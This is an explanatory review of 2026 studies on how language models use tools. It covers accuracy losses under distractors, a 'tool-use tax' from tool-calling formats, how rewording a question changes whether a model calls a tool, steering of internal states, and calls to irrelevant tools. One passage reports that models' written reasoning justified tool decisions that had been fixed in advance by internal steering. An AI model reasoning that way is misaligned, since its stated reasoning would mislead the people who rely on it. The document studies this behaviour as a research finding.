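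Newer models make the same kind of mistake. In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on arithmetic problems in Bangla. The distractors were quantities that belong to other people, irrelevant properties of the same objects, or events that were planned and then cancelled. On two sets of problems with distractors, GPT-4.1 scored 64.9% and 63.2% when it reasoned in words, but 56.0% and 49.6% when it wrote programs. About 95% of the programs ran, so most of the wrong answers came from programs that ran but computed the wrong thing. GPT-4.1 was therefore less accurate with programs than with words when distractors were present, but without a score for its programs on the original problems, we can't tell whether distractors lowered its accuracy more.

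### What the tool-calling format costs

The models in those experiments wrote programs as ordinary text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues instead used the models' native tool-calling interfaces and tried to measure how much the format itself lowers accuracy. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on 500 GSM8K problems with a calculator, and on 357 HotpotQA questions with a retrieval tool. HotpotQA contains factual questions that require combining information from several passages.

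Each question came with numbered pieces of text, and the prompt warned the model that some of them were noise. GPT-4o-mini wrote four types of distractor. In one original problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the distractors look like this:

- Thematic background adds general facts about the subject, such as that sellers often sell clips in bulk during seasonal events.
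- A semantic paraphrase repeats the evidence: "In April, Natalia's clip sales reached 48 units."
- A similar-entity distractor describes someone else, such as Marcus, who sold clips to different customers last summer.
- Hedged uncertainty turns evidence into rumour: Natalia "reportedly" sold clips to a number of friends.

The instructions let GPT-4o-mini use numbers only in the paraphrases, and only numbers already in the evidence. This makes the test mild in one respect, because a model had no irrelevant number to put into the calculator. With the distractors in GSM-Plus, models often entered irrelevant numbers.

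Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared four main conditions: chain of thought, a prompt in the style of function calling with no tool, a tool that the model could call but that returned nothing useful, and a working tool. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over the clean problems and the four types of distractor.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
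| Function-calling style, no tool | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| Tool that returns nothing useful | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Working calculator | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |

The differences between neighbouring rows add up to the total effect of giving the model a tool:

total effect = style effect + protocol effect + execution effect

For Qwen3-4B, this is

−33.36 = −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44

The style of the prompt barely lowered accuracy, having to make tool calls lowered it by 54.20 points, and getting real results back raised it by 21.44. The net loss was 15.64 points for Qwen3-32B and 14.12 for GPT-4.1-mini. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues call the accuracy lost to the tool-calling format a "tool-use tax"; it is also called protocol cost.

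The formula always adds up because each intermediate accuracy is added once and subtracted once, but its terms are not necessarily separate causes. The protocol effect probably overstates how much the format lowers accuracy. The prompt for the model with tools told it to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to do any itself. A model that follows this instruction can't do the arithmetic when the calculator returns nothing useful, so some of the 54.20 points must come from the missing result. Combining the protocol and execution effects is safer. Their sum, −32.76 points, is the difference in accuracy between using a working calculator and using a similar prompt with no calculator.

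The prompts also differ in where they place the answer. With chain of thought, the model had to write its calculation before its answer, but with tools, it had to give the answer before a short explanation. Putting the answer first could lower accuracy, apart from any effect of the calculator.

On HotpotQA, tools lowered scores by between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The loss was largest for Qwen3-4B, at 2.47 points. Its execution effect of +15.63 outweighed its protocol effect of −14.23, so the net loss came from the style of the prompt, which lowered the score by 3.87 points. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that an arithmetic problem needs a chain of steps, and one bad step spoils the answer, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or from what it learned in training.

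The paper presents the tool-use tax as a problem that arises under distractors, but on GSM8K the tax was larger without them. On clean problems, the models with a calculator scored 39.8, 16.4 and 17.8 points below chain of thought. With distractors, the average gaps were 31.8, 15.5 and 13.2 points. Consistent with this, removing all the distracting text but keeping the calculator raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 4.0 for Qwen3-32B, and lowered it by 0.6 for GPT-4.1-mini.

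Most of the failures were in the calculation. The models averaged between 1.05 and 1.45 calculator calls per problem, and the most common failure was too little computation. When the experimenters replaced the calculator with one that returned the correct final answer whatever the model typed in, accuracy rose to 89.2% for Qwen3-4B and 93.4% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1-mini reached 82.2%, so it still gave a wrong answer on almost 18% of problems after the tool had returned the right one.

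The effect of tool instructions on accuracy also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Qwen and Kimi models in two such programs, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, on hard science questions and competition mathematics, with and without tool descriptions and related instructions in the prompt. Removing this text lowered average accuracy in three of four comparisons with ZeroClaw but raised it in three of four with OpenCode. On 30 competition problems with four attempts each, Kimi in OpenCode was correct in 116 of 120 attempts without tools and 104 with them. But it solved all 30 problems at least once with tools, and 29 without them. The tools made Kimi less reliable on problems it could already solve, but may have helped it solve one that it otherwise missed.

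### When the model does not need the tool

The calculator did correct many answers, but the models could already solve most of those problems without it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues counted the GSM8K problems that a model solved with the working calculator but not with the useless one, and checked how many it had also solved by chain of thought. Qwen3-4B had solved 603 of 673 (89.6%), Qwen3-32B 94.0% and GPT-4.1-mini 95.4%. The researchers call this capability overlap. If a model can already do most of what a tool does, the tool's results add little, but the tool-calling protocol still hurts the model's performance.

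The percentages would be high for almost any selection of cases, because chain of thought solved between 85% and 91% of them all. The number of cases that only the calculator solved is more informative. Out of 2,500 cases (500 problems in five versions), the calculator solved 70 that Qwen3-4B had failed with chain of thought, 40 for Qwen3-32B and 36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Even if tool calling had also solved every case that chain of thought did, these additional cases would have raised accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points over chain of thought.

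On HotpotQA, the overlap was 88.0% for Qwen3-4B, 67.2% for Qwen3-32B and 56.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. Retrieval was more likely to give the two larger models something they could not work out without it, but it corrected fewer than 60 answers for each, so a low overlap doesn't guarantee a large benefit.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found a similar overlap in tasks with images. In many of the cases where a tool appeared to make a real contribution, the model could also solve the task without it. The study describes much of the tool use it observed as a learned reflex, only weakly connected to whether the model needed the tool. In *TIDE-Bench* (2026), access to Python likewise brought only weak gains in accuracy on mathematics, although it sometimes shortened the model's written reasoning.

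When a model cannot do the work in words, however, a tool can be worth using even if the protocol for calling it introduces many errors. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested models on symbolic calculations they could not do without code. When the experimenters disabled code execution partway through, accuracy on the next step was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than a random guess among 220 options. The models could still see their earlier work, and further attempts did not help.

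### Lower accuracy, smaller drop

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that tools do not necessarily help under distractors. Their results support this for accuracy but are less clear about robustness. Similar-entity distractors lowered chain-of-thought accuracy on GSM8K more than any other type did, and the next table shows their effect on both datasets. A negative drop means that accuracy rose.

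| Dataset and model | Without tools: clean / distractor | Drop | With tools: clean / distractor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 91.0% / 81.4% | 9.6 | 51.2% / 48.0% | 3.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 94.0% / 89.4% | 4.6 | 77.6% / 73.8% | 3.8 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.2% / 89.2% | 4.0 | 75.4% / 76.6% | −1.2 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 75.6% / 74.0% | 1.7 | 74.5% / 70.9% | 3.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 83.8% / 84.9% | −1.1 | 84.6% / 80.1% | 4.5 |
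| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% / 88.0% | 0.0 | 87.1% / 87.1% | 0.0 |

On GSM8K, the version with a calculator was less accurate in every row but had the smaller drop. The other distractors gave much the same result. Across three models and four types of distractor, the version with tools had the smaller drop in 11 of 12 comparisons. On HotpotQA, it had the larger drop in 10 of 12, with one tie. The differences on HotpotQA are mostly small, and the 12 comparisons are not independent, because those that share a model also share a clean score. Still, the pattern in the arithmetic results does not hold in general.

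The smaller drop on GSM8K is also weak evidence that a calculator protects against distraction. Qwen3-4B with a calculator had already failed 244 of the 500 clean problems, so distractors could cause new failures only on the other 256. Many of the problems that chain of thought failed only after a distractor was added may have been among those 244. The relative drop, which partly accounts for the lower starting accuracy, is still smaller with the calculator, at 6.3% compared with 10.5%. But the 256 problems may simply have been the easier ones. To find out, we would need to compare the two versions on problems that both solve without a distractor.

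Some of the results are probably noise, such as GPT-4.1-mini's rise of 1.2 points, which is a net gain of six problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy with a calculator rose by 6.2 points under hedged uncertainty, which is harder to attribute to chance. The rumours may have led it to work more carefully, since its average number of calculator calls rose from 1.26 to 1.43, and its most common failure was doing too little computation.

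These results don't support conclusions about tools in general. GSM8K problems are so easy that a calculator has little to correct. On GSM-Hard, which uses seven-digit numbers, the calculator's benefit might have outweighed the same loss from the protocol. A calculator also handles one expression at a time, while a code interpreter can store intermediate results and finish the whole problem in one call. The models tested, two of them small, are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

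### Longer distractors and agents

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, used far more text. They preceded the question with random documents, unrelated chat histories or "hard negatives", which are passages that look relevant but do not help. Most of these distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens. They then compared reasoning models with agents built on the same models, which could plan in several steps and use tools such as retrievers and calculators. The agents did better than the reasoning models on clean questions but worse with all three kinds of distractor.

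Here the agents began with higher accuracy and ended with lower accuracy, so their larger drop can't be the result of a low starting level. The results of Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA have a similar shape: with tools it was 0.8 points better on clean questions, but worse with three of the four distractors. Lee and colleagues attribute the agents' losses to misplaced trust in distractors, which the agents treated as evidence and carried into later steps. Some agents also called the retriever again on the basis of irrelevant text and so collected more of it. (What happens when a tool itself returns wrong content is a separate problem.)

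Distractors lower scores much more on some tasks than on others, even without the agent framework. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics, but from 87.3% to 37.4% on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages. On a test of handling shop customers' requests by calling tools, its score fell from 74.8% to 25.2%. Unrelated chat histories alone lowered its score on that test to 40.0%.

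The largest loss in the study, 80.6%, depends partly on how the scores were averaged. It is the drop in a small model's harmonic mean across 11 scores. One score near zero can pull a harmonic mean down sharply, and the model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 0.8% on the shop test. The ordinary mean of the same scores falls from 48.5% to 26.8%, a loss of about 45%.

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested agents that use tools and found no close relationship between their reasoning ability and their robustness to noise. Reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise and instead made up explanations that incorporated it.

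Misleading text can also appear in a picture. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count things in photographs that suggest a wrong number, such as six bottles in packaging printed with "24". They asked each question with and without a cue, such as an instruction to ignore numbers written in the image. The cue raised the accuracy of six recent models by 12.1 to 22.1 points. Agents with a code interpreter were more accurate, but the benefit of the cue was 2.48 to 7.17 points larger for them, so the interpreter helped more when the prompt had already told the model what to ignore. SAM3, a tool that marks out the objects in an image, reduced the benefit of the cue by 4.52 points. This may be because it helps identify what should be counted, which the misleading numbers interfere with.

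### Making models harder to distract

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it can ignore irrelevant information. When Shi and colleagues added this instruction, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8% with chain of thought but only from 54.4% to 56.7% with programs. A worked example that contained a distractor helped programs more, raising accuracy to 62.2%.

Al Nazi and colleagues make the choice of relevant information part of the program. Their model lists every quantity and operation in a graph and marks each as relevant or as a distractor, and an interpreter evaluates only the items that lead to the answer. To test the marks, they trained Gemma-3-12B with and without them, using data with no added distractors. On one set of problems, distractors lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 60.4% without marks (15.8 points) and from 76.8% to 65.4% with marks (11.4 points). GPT-4.1 also did better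 with this method than with ordinary programs or chain of thought, which suggests that programs have trouble because of how the model chooses their inputs, not because of running code.

Training can also directly reward a model for picking out the useful source. Lee and colleagues combined this reward with one for correct answers, and Qwen3-4B's average score with hard negatives rose from 24.6% to 33.4%. Rewarding correct answers alone raised the score to 31.5%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general.

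Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried to recover the accuracy lost to tool calling without retraining the model. Their method, G-STEP, is a small classifier that runs when the model is about to give its final answer. It uses the calls and text so far to estimate the probability that more work is needed. If the probability is at least 5%, G-STEP sends the model back to check the evidence and call the calculator again. A second version also tells the model to reason in words before the next call.

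They trained the gate on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% with the instruction to reason in words. That closed about 76% of the gap to chain of thought. The better version closed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and only 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. On HotpotQA, there was little accuracy to recover, and Qwen3-32B gained none. Because the threshold is so low, some of the improvement may come from asking the model to look again. The further gain from reasoning in words also means that part of the improvement came from restoring the chain of thought that the tool-calling format had displaced. Even with the gate, all three models were less accurate on both datasets than they were without tools.

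## Does rewording a question change whether the model calls a tool?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how often models call tools when only the wording of a question changes. For several models, call frequency depended heavily on the wording, while others called tools at a steady rate. When Qwen3-8B had to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, for example, it went wrong only under the one wording where it did not call its tool. Tools that always returned the right answer raised accuracy, but because of this variation they also made comparisons between models less stable.

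### Five wordings, with and without tools

Six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters answered questions from five domains. The 504 questions about molecules and 504 about graphs (networks of points and links) suit tools best, because one tool returns the answer to each question. In the 361 questions about written music, the tools give the correct answer for nearly all bar counts but for only 63% of questions about the key. For the 500 questions about financial tables and 336 mathematics problems, the tools return intermediate values, such as one row of a table, which the model has to combine.

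Each question came in five wordings, none of which mentions tools. In the multiple-choice domains, one wording starts with the question and ends "Answer with the letter of the correct option only," while another starts with the molecule, graph or score and ends "Respond with only the option letter." Each molecule also came in four notations, such as a string of symbols or a chemical name. Comparing the 15 pairs of models in each notation gives 60 comparisons for molecules.

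Tools change several things at once: the model sees a longer prompt, writes more text, decides whether to call and receives new information. To separate these effects, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the same questions under matched conditions:

- Direct answer: the model answers straight after the word "ANSWER:".
- Reasoning: the model writes freely before it answers, without tools.
- Plain-text loop: the model can make up to six calls before it answers.
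- Empty tools: the loop stays the same, but every tool returns "no information".
- Supplied report: the prompt already contains the report that the right tool would return, so the model has no call to make.

If a comparison is stable when the models are given the report but unstable in the loop, this is probably because the models do not always obtain the report.

They also checked the scoring. A common shortcut is to take the most probable answer letter at the start of the model's reply. With this shortcut, the median spread across wordings on graphs was 25 points. Reading the letter after "ANSWER:" instead reduced it to five.

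### Higher accuracy, wider spread

Tools raised accuracy over a direct answer by 23 to 56 points on molecules, 11 to 24 on graphs and 10 to 15 on music. Empty tools changed accuracy by at most 10 points in these domains, so the gains came mainly from the tools' output. All six models were less accurate on tables with tools than when they reasoned in words, and four of the six were also less accurate on mathematics.

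Compared with reasoning in words, the loop widened the wording spread in 37 of 60 comparisons on molecules and narrowed it in two. The median spread on molecules was 17 points with the loop and two points with the supplied report. The loop also widened the spread in 12 of 45 comparisons on graphs, 17 of 45 on music, 15 of 45 on tables and five of 15 on mathematics. Before running the experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted that tools would halve the spread for every pair of models.

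Rewording the question reversed the ranking of some pairs of models. In four of the 15 pairs on molecules, four on music and two on mathematics, one model led by more than five points under one wording and trailed by more than five under another. No pair reversed like this when the models reasoned in words or answered directly. On average, someone who chose the best model under one wording would lose only about three points under the others on music, and less than one point elsewhere.

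With the supplied report, no model's accuracy varied by more than six points across wordings in the multiple-choice domains. With tools, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on graphs varied by 24 points. The largest variation was 36 points, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics.

Answers based on the supplied report could be stable because nearly all of them were right, which leaves little room for change. To test this, the researchers replaced 20% of the graph reports and 27% of the molecule reports with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by up to 26 points, but the spread was no wider than for direct answers in any of 105 comparisons. Wording can still matter after a call. *MemToC* (2026), a study of conflicts between a model's memory and a tool's result, found that how often a model followed an incorrect result varied by 11 to 18 points across three wordings of the same questions.

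### How skipped calls change accuracy

Let c be a model's call frequency under one wording, a₁ its accuracy on the questions where it calls, and a₀ its accuracy on the others. The two groups of questions add up to the total:

accuracy = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀ = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

This is true by definition for any model. It is useful for molecules because a₁ barely changes there: a model that called a tool was right 97% to 100% of the time under every wording. Suppose that a₁ is 0.98 and a₀ is 0.45, which is close to Qwen3-8B's accuracy of 43% when it answers directly. Qwen3-8B's call frequency varied by 43 points across the five wordings. Its accuracy would then vary by

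0.43 × (0.98 − 0.45) ≈ 0.23

or 23 points, although the tool's reports never changed. Qwen3-30B-A3B called at the same rate under every wording and answered nearly every question correctly. The gap between the two models would therefore also vary by about 23 points. If both models skipped calls under the same wordings, the changes would partly cancel, but the six models barely agreed on which wordings led to fewer calls.

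Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that changes in call frequency account for 94% of the variation in the gaps between models on molecules, 75% on graphs and 57% on music, but 6% on tables and 7% on mathematics. These percentages reflect a correlation between calls and accuracy, which doesn't prove that the calls caused the change. For example, a model might skip the tool mostly on questions it finds easy or hard.

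The results for individual questions support the view that changes in tool calling cause changes in correctness. Among the four models whose call frequency varied most on molecules, when a model called the tool under some wordings of a question but not others, its answer also changed between right and wrong on 58% to 63% of questions. When its decision to call stayed the same, its answer changed in this way on only 0.5% to 28% of questions. Decisions on individual questions can also change while the overall call frequency stays steady. Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency on graphs varied by only six percentage points, yet it switched between calling and not calling on 38% of the questions, because the switches mostly cancelled out.

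### What makes a model call more consistently?

The researchers then changed the loop for molecules in several ways. The table shows how much each model's call frequency varied across wordings, in points, with its mean call frequency in brackets. The last column counts the comparisons in which the spread was wider with tools than with direct answers.

| Loop | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Wider comparisons |
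|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 (84%) | 27 (50%) | 22 (89%) | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the text budget | 41 (85%) | 25 (53%) | not tested | 4 of 4 |
| Half of the reports wrong | 42 (84%) | 25 (49%) | 23 (89%) | 0 of 12 |
| Same closing sentence in all wordings | 35 (83%) | 21 (68%) | 8 (95%) | 7 of 12 |
| Answer without a call refused once | 1 (99%) | 14 (77%) | 21 (91%) | 1 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 7 (97%) | 6 (94%) | 0 (100%) | 0 of 12 |
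| Third tool description | 34 (88%) | 30 (64%) | 11 (98%) | 9 of 12 |
| Native interface | 0 (100%) | not tested | 0 (100%) | 0 of 12 |

(The count for the native interface includes Mistral-Small-24B in place of Phi-4. In the original loop, that group also had a wider spread in 10 of 12 comparisons.)

The larger text budget tests whether the models ran out of space before they could call a tool. It nearly eliminated answers cut off by the limit, but call frequencies varied as much as before. With wrong reports, the models' calling stayed the same, but the extra spread disappeared because each call added less accuracy. In the formula, if half of the reports are wrong and the model believes them all, a₁ falls from 0.98 to about 0.49. A call then adds four points of accuracy instead of 53, so a 43-point change in call frequency moves accuracy by about two points. With 10% and 30% of reports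 wrong, the number of wider comparisons fell to eight and six, respectively.

Giving every wording the same closing sentence tests the effect of phrases such as "Respond with only the option letter." A model could reasonably take this as an instruction to answer at once, so skipping the tool would be following the user's request instead of reacting to a harmless rewording. The closing sentence seems to explain Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on graphs, where its call frequency varied by 69 points across the original wordings but by nine once the closing sentences matched. It also explains why Qwen2.5-72B, on molecules, called a tool in at most 3% of cases under the wording that asks for the bare letter and in at least 61% under the others. With matching closing sentences, it called a tool every time. But Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 still varied by more than 20 points on molecules, so the closing sentence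 is not the only cause.

Rejecting a first answer given without a tool call made Qwen3-8B call the tool almost every time, but the other two models often answered again without calling it. One rewrite of the tool description helped a lot, while another helped little. When the researchers moved the description into the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, Qwen3-8B called the tool under every wording of the molecule questions, but Llama-3.1-8B's variation across wordings rose from 22 to 52 points.

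### Why the native interface helps only sometimes

With the native interface, all three models tested called a tool for every molecule question. One call returns the answer, so the wording could affect little else. The next table compares how much call frequency varied, in points, in the plain-text loop and with the native interface.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B: text / native | Llama-3.1-8B: text / native | Mistral-Small-24B: text / native |
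|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 43 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 26 / 0 |
| Graphs | 10 / 1 | 69 / 1 | 6 / 7 |
| Music | 34 / 10 | 48 / 1 | 24 / 23 |
| Tables | 36 / 1 | 45 / 0 | 29 / 63 |
| Mathematics | 9 / 60 | 6 / 0 | 10 / 12 |

With native tool calling, Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency on tables ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the wording. Qwen3-8B's call frequency on mathematics ranged from 24% to 84%, a much wider range than in the plain-text loop. This is probably because a model can attempt these problems without a tool, so calling one remains optional even in a format it was trained to use.

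Calling a tool every time would not be enough either, because the model still has to pick the right row, write the right calculation and combine the results, and the wording can affect each of these steps. The loop itself also causes trouble. On tables, empty tools widened the spread in 32 of 45 comparisons, more than twice as many as working tools did. In 17% to 68% of cases, four models kept calling the empty tools until they reached the six-call limit. With the native interface, Qwen3-8B still did this on 44% of table questions.

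In another test on graphs, the value of a tool call depended on what the tool returned. The researchers left only two tools, one that lists a point's neighbours and one that checks whether two points are linked. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with tools fell from 83% to 61%, slightly below the 63% it reached by answering directly. Using tools widened the spread in none of nine comparisons, down from four when a tool could return the answer itself. The more limited tools made the comparisons more stable, but only by removing much of the benefit of using tools.

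### How far the result extends

The models tested are all open and have 4 to 72 billion parameters, well short of the strongest models of late 2026. Size alone doesn't predict the result. In the Qwen3 family, rewording a question affected whether the 4B and 8B models called a tool but barely affected the models from 14B upwards. However, the 72B model from the previous generation varied the most of all. Reasoning at length before answering doesn't ensure that a model calls a tool either. Qwen3-8B called one on 12% of molecule questions with its thinking mode on, compared with 84% with it off.

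Five wordings are also a small sample. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski allowed for chance in the choice of both wordings and questions, only six of the 37 wider molecule comparisons remained clearly wider. But tests of three of the models on five new wordings showed no sign that the original five were unusual. Two of the three model pairs reversed in rank on molecules under the new wordings, and using all ten wordings made the median spread almost three times as wide. The experiment is good evidence that rewording can change rankings through tool calls, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers mostly chose domains where direct answers already showed some sensitivity to wording. They left out GSM8K because two of the models already scored 95% and 97% on it.

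### How a word can stop a call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked inside models to find why rewording a request can change whether they call a tool. They changed one verb in coding requests, for example from "write" to "discuss", and kept 500 pairs of requests in which the change made Qwen3-8B answer in text instead of calling a tool. Discussing code is a different task from writing it, so a text answer may well be right. The pairs therefore don't measure robustness, but they help show how the model chooses between calling a tool and answering in text.

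The prompt contained general instructions, the tool's schema and a template for writing a call. The template alone made a call almost certain, whether the request was neutral or used a verb such as "discuss", and removing it nearly eliminated calls. Adding the schema made the decision depend more on the request. With the full prompt, the probability of a call averaged 85% for neutral requests and 0.4% for the others. Gong and colleagues conclude that the prompt sets calling as the default and that certain words suppress it. "Respond with only the option letter" might suppress calls in the same way, but they did not test such phrases.

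The researchers also tested the cause directly, using the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text internally. They averaged the difference between these numbers for the two kinds of request, just before the model starts its reply. Adding this difference made Qwen3-8B call a tool on every test request that it would otherwise have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped every call. In long customer-service conversations with many tools, the same adjustment stopped only 36.7% of calls and produced new ones in 70.0% of cases. A random adjustment of equal size had almost no effect. This internal signal therefore strongly influences whether the model calls a tool, but other factors also matter in realistic conversations.

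Reasoning before a call does not necessarily correct a bad decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two reasoning models and could predict whether they would call a tool from their internal states before any reasoning was written. Adjusting those states at the strongest setting changed the models' decisions in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it cannot play music. After the adjustment, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

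### Calling a tool because the request fits

Models can also make such mistakes without anyone adjusting them. Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks sales for the Nintendo Switch. The tool cannot help, but it takes a game title and a region, and the request contains both. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term "structural alignment bias" for the tendency to call the tool anyway. They built 5,050 cases in which every detail in the request fits an argument of the tool but the tool does the wrong job.

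When requests were paired with random tools, five models made a call in at most 0.16% of cases. When the request fitted the tool's arguments, the models made a call in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases. Adding four more details to the requests, with a matching argument for each, raised the rate to as much as 90.4%. A more detailed request can therefore make an error more likely, because it gives the model more to put into the call.

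Comparing with random tools exaggerates the effect of the arguments, because a tool for the wrong games console is also much closer to the topic than a random tool. A better test replaced just one argument, for example by swapping the region for a setting that includes downloadable extras, which the user hadn't mentioned. This cut Qwen3-8B's error rate from 53.4% to 23.2%, so the fit of a single argument mattered a great deal. The remaining errors could come from the similar topic or from the arguments that still fitted.

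Liu and colleagues also checked whether similar wording could explain the errors. They moved details such as "male" from the arguments into the tool description, which made the description more similar to the request but left the model fewer arguments to fill in. Errors became less common. For Qwen3-8B, moving four details reduced the error rate from 83.1% to 57.1%.

Telling Qwen3-8B to point out when no tool was suitable reduced its errors on the basic test from 30.4% to 19.9%. Strengthening the internal connections that check a tool's purpose, and weakening those that match arguments, reduced them to 4.3%. Showing the model a full example of a correct refusal raised errors to 63.7%, perhaps because the example contained another complete tool definition. Being larger did not help either, since Qwen3-32B made more errors than the three smaller Qwen3 models on the set with one added detail.

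These tests offered one tool in a single exchange, to models of at most 32 billion parameters. Stronger models also call irrelevant tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found that on a standard test in which no tool fits the request, leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 wrongly called one in about 20% of cases on average, and open models did so in 37.5%.

An unnecessary tool can lower a model's accuracy even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Without tools, the models answered 98.2% correctly. With a related tool that the question didn't need, such as one that looks up astronomical data, they answered 63.5% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool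 only 7.8% of the time. It could identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

Llama 3.3 70B failed differently, calling the unnecessary tool in 76% of cases and answering only 38% of the questions correctly. Grok 4.1 Fast got every question right with the tool available. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%. Judged by call frequency alone, Flash-Lite would have looked like one of the best models in the study, so studies need to report call frequency and accuracy together.

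### Can a model tell when it needs a tool?

A model should call a tool when it would otherwise fail, however someone words the question. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined this need separately for each model. They asked each model every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model answered wrongly at least once. Then they offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA test, and recorded whether the model called the tool.

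| Model and task | Needed a tool, did not call | Did not need a tool, called | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% |
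| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, factual | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% |

An unnecessary call counts as a mismatch even if it leads to a correct answer, so the mismatch is not an error rate. The definition is also strict, because a model that is right nine times out of ten counts as needing help. Even so, the models both overuse and underuse tools. Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often but searched too rarely, so a general instruction to use tools more often, or less often, would not fix both problems.

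Cheng and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other whether it was about to call one. Both were often accurate, though the first was less so on factual questions. Each classifier relies on a direction in the model's internal space, and the two directions should be similar if models call tools because they need them. At the point where the model chooses its next word, the directions were close to perpendicular, so the two signals were almost unrelated. In most cases where the model called a tool it didn't need, or didn't call one it needed, the first classifier had correctly predicted whether it needed one. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

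It may be too strong to say that a model "knows" when it needs a tool. Harder arithmetic problems contain longer expressions and bigger numbers, and a classifier could use those features to predict failure even if the model doesn't assess its own ability. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat stronger evidence. Its tasks cover arithmetic, facts and tracing the steps of a procedure, at three levels of difficulty. Even among tasks of the same level, a classifier predicted whether a model needed a tool with scores of 0.83 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. But the classifier was trained and tested on tasks from the same 15 environments, so it may partly have learned which kinds of task a model tends to fail.

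The signal can improve decisions, whatever it represents. When Cheng and colleagues used their classifier to force or block calls, the mismatch fell by 35% to 77%. The largest improvement was for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, from 41.6% to 9.4%. But Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only 14.5% of all the problems, so never calling it would have reduced the mismatch to 14.5%. The benefit is clearer for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, where the classifier reduced the mismatch to 14.8%, while never calling would have left it at about 41%.

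Instructions control tool calls less selectively. When Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, the models made fewer calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy per skipped call on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool also failed for two Llama models, which wrote that they would use a tool but then produced almost no valid calls. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Having a classifier choose the first sentence of the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", worked better, reducing calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

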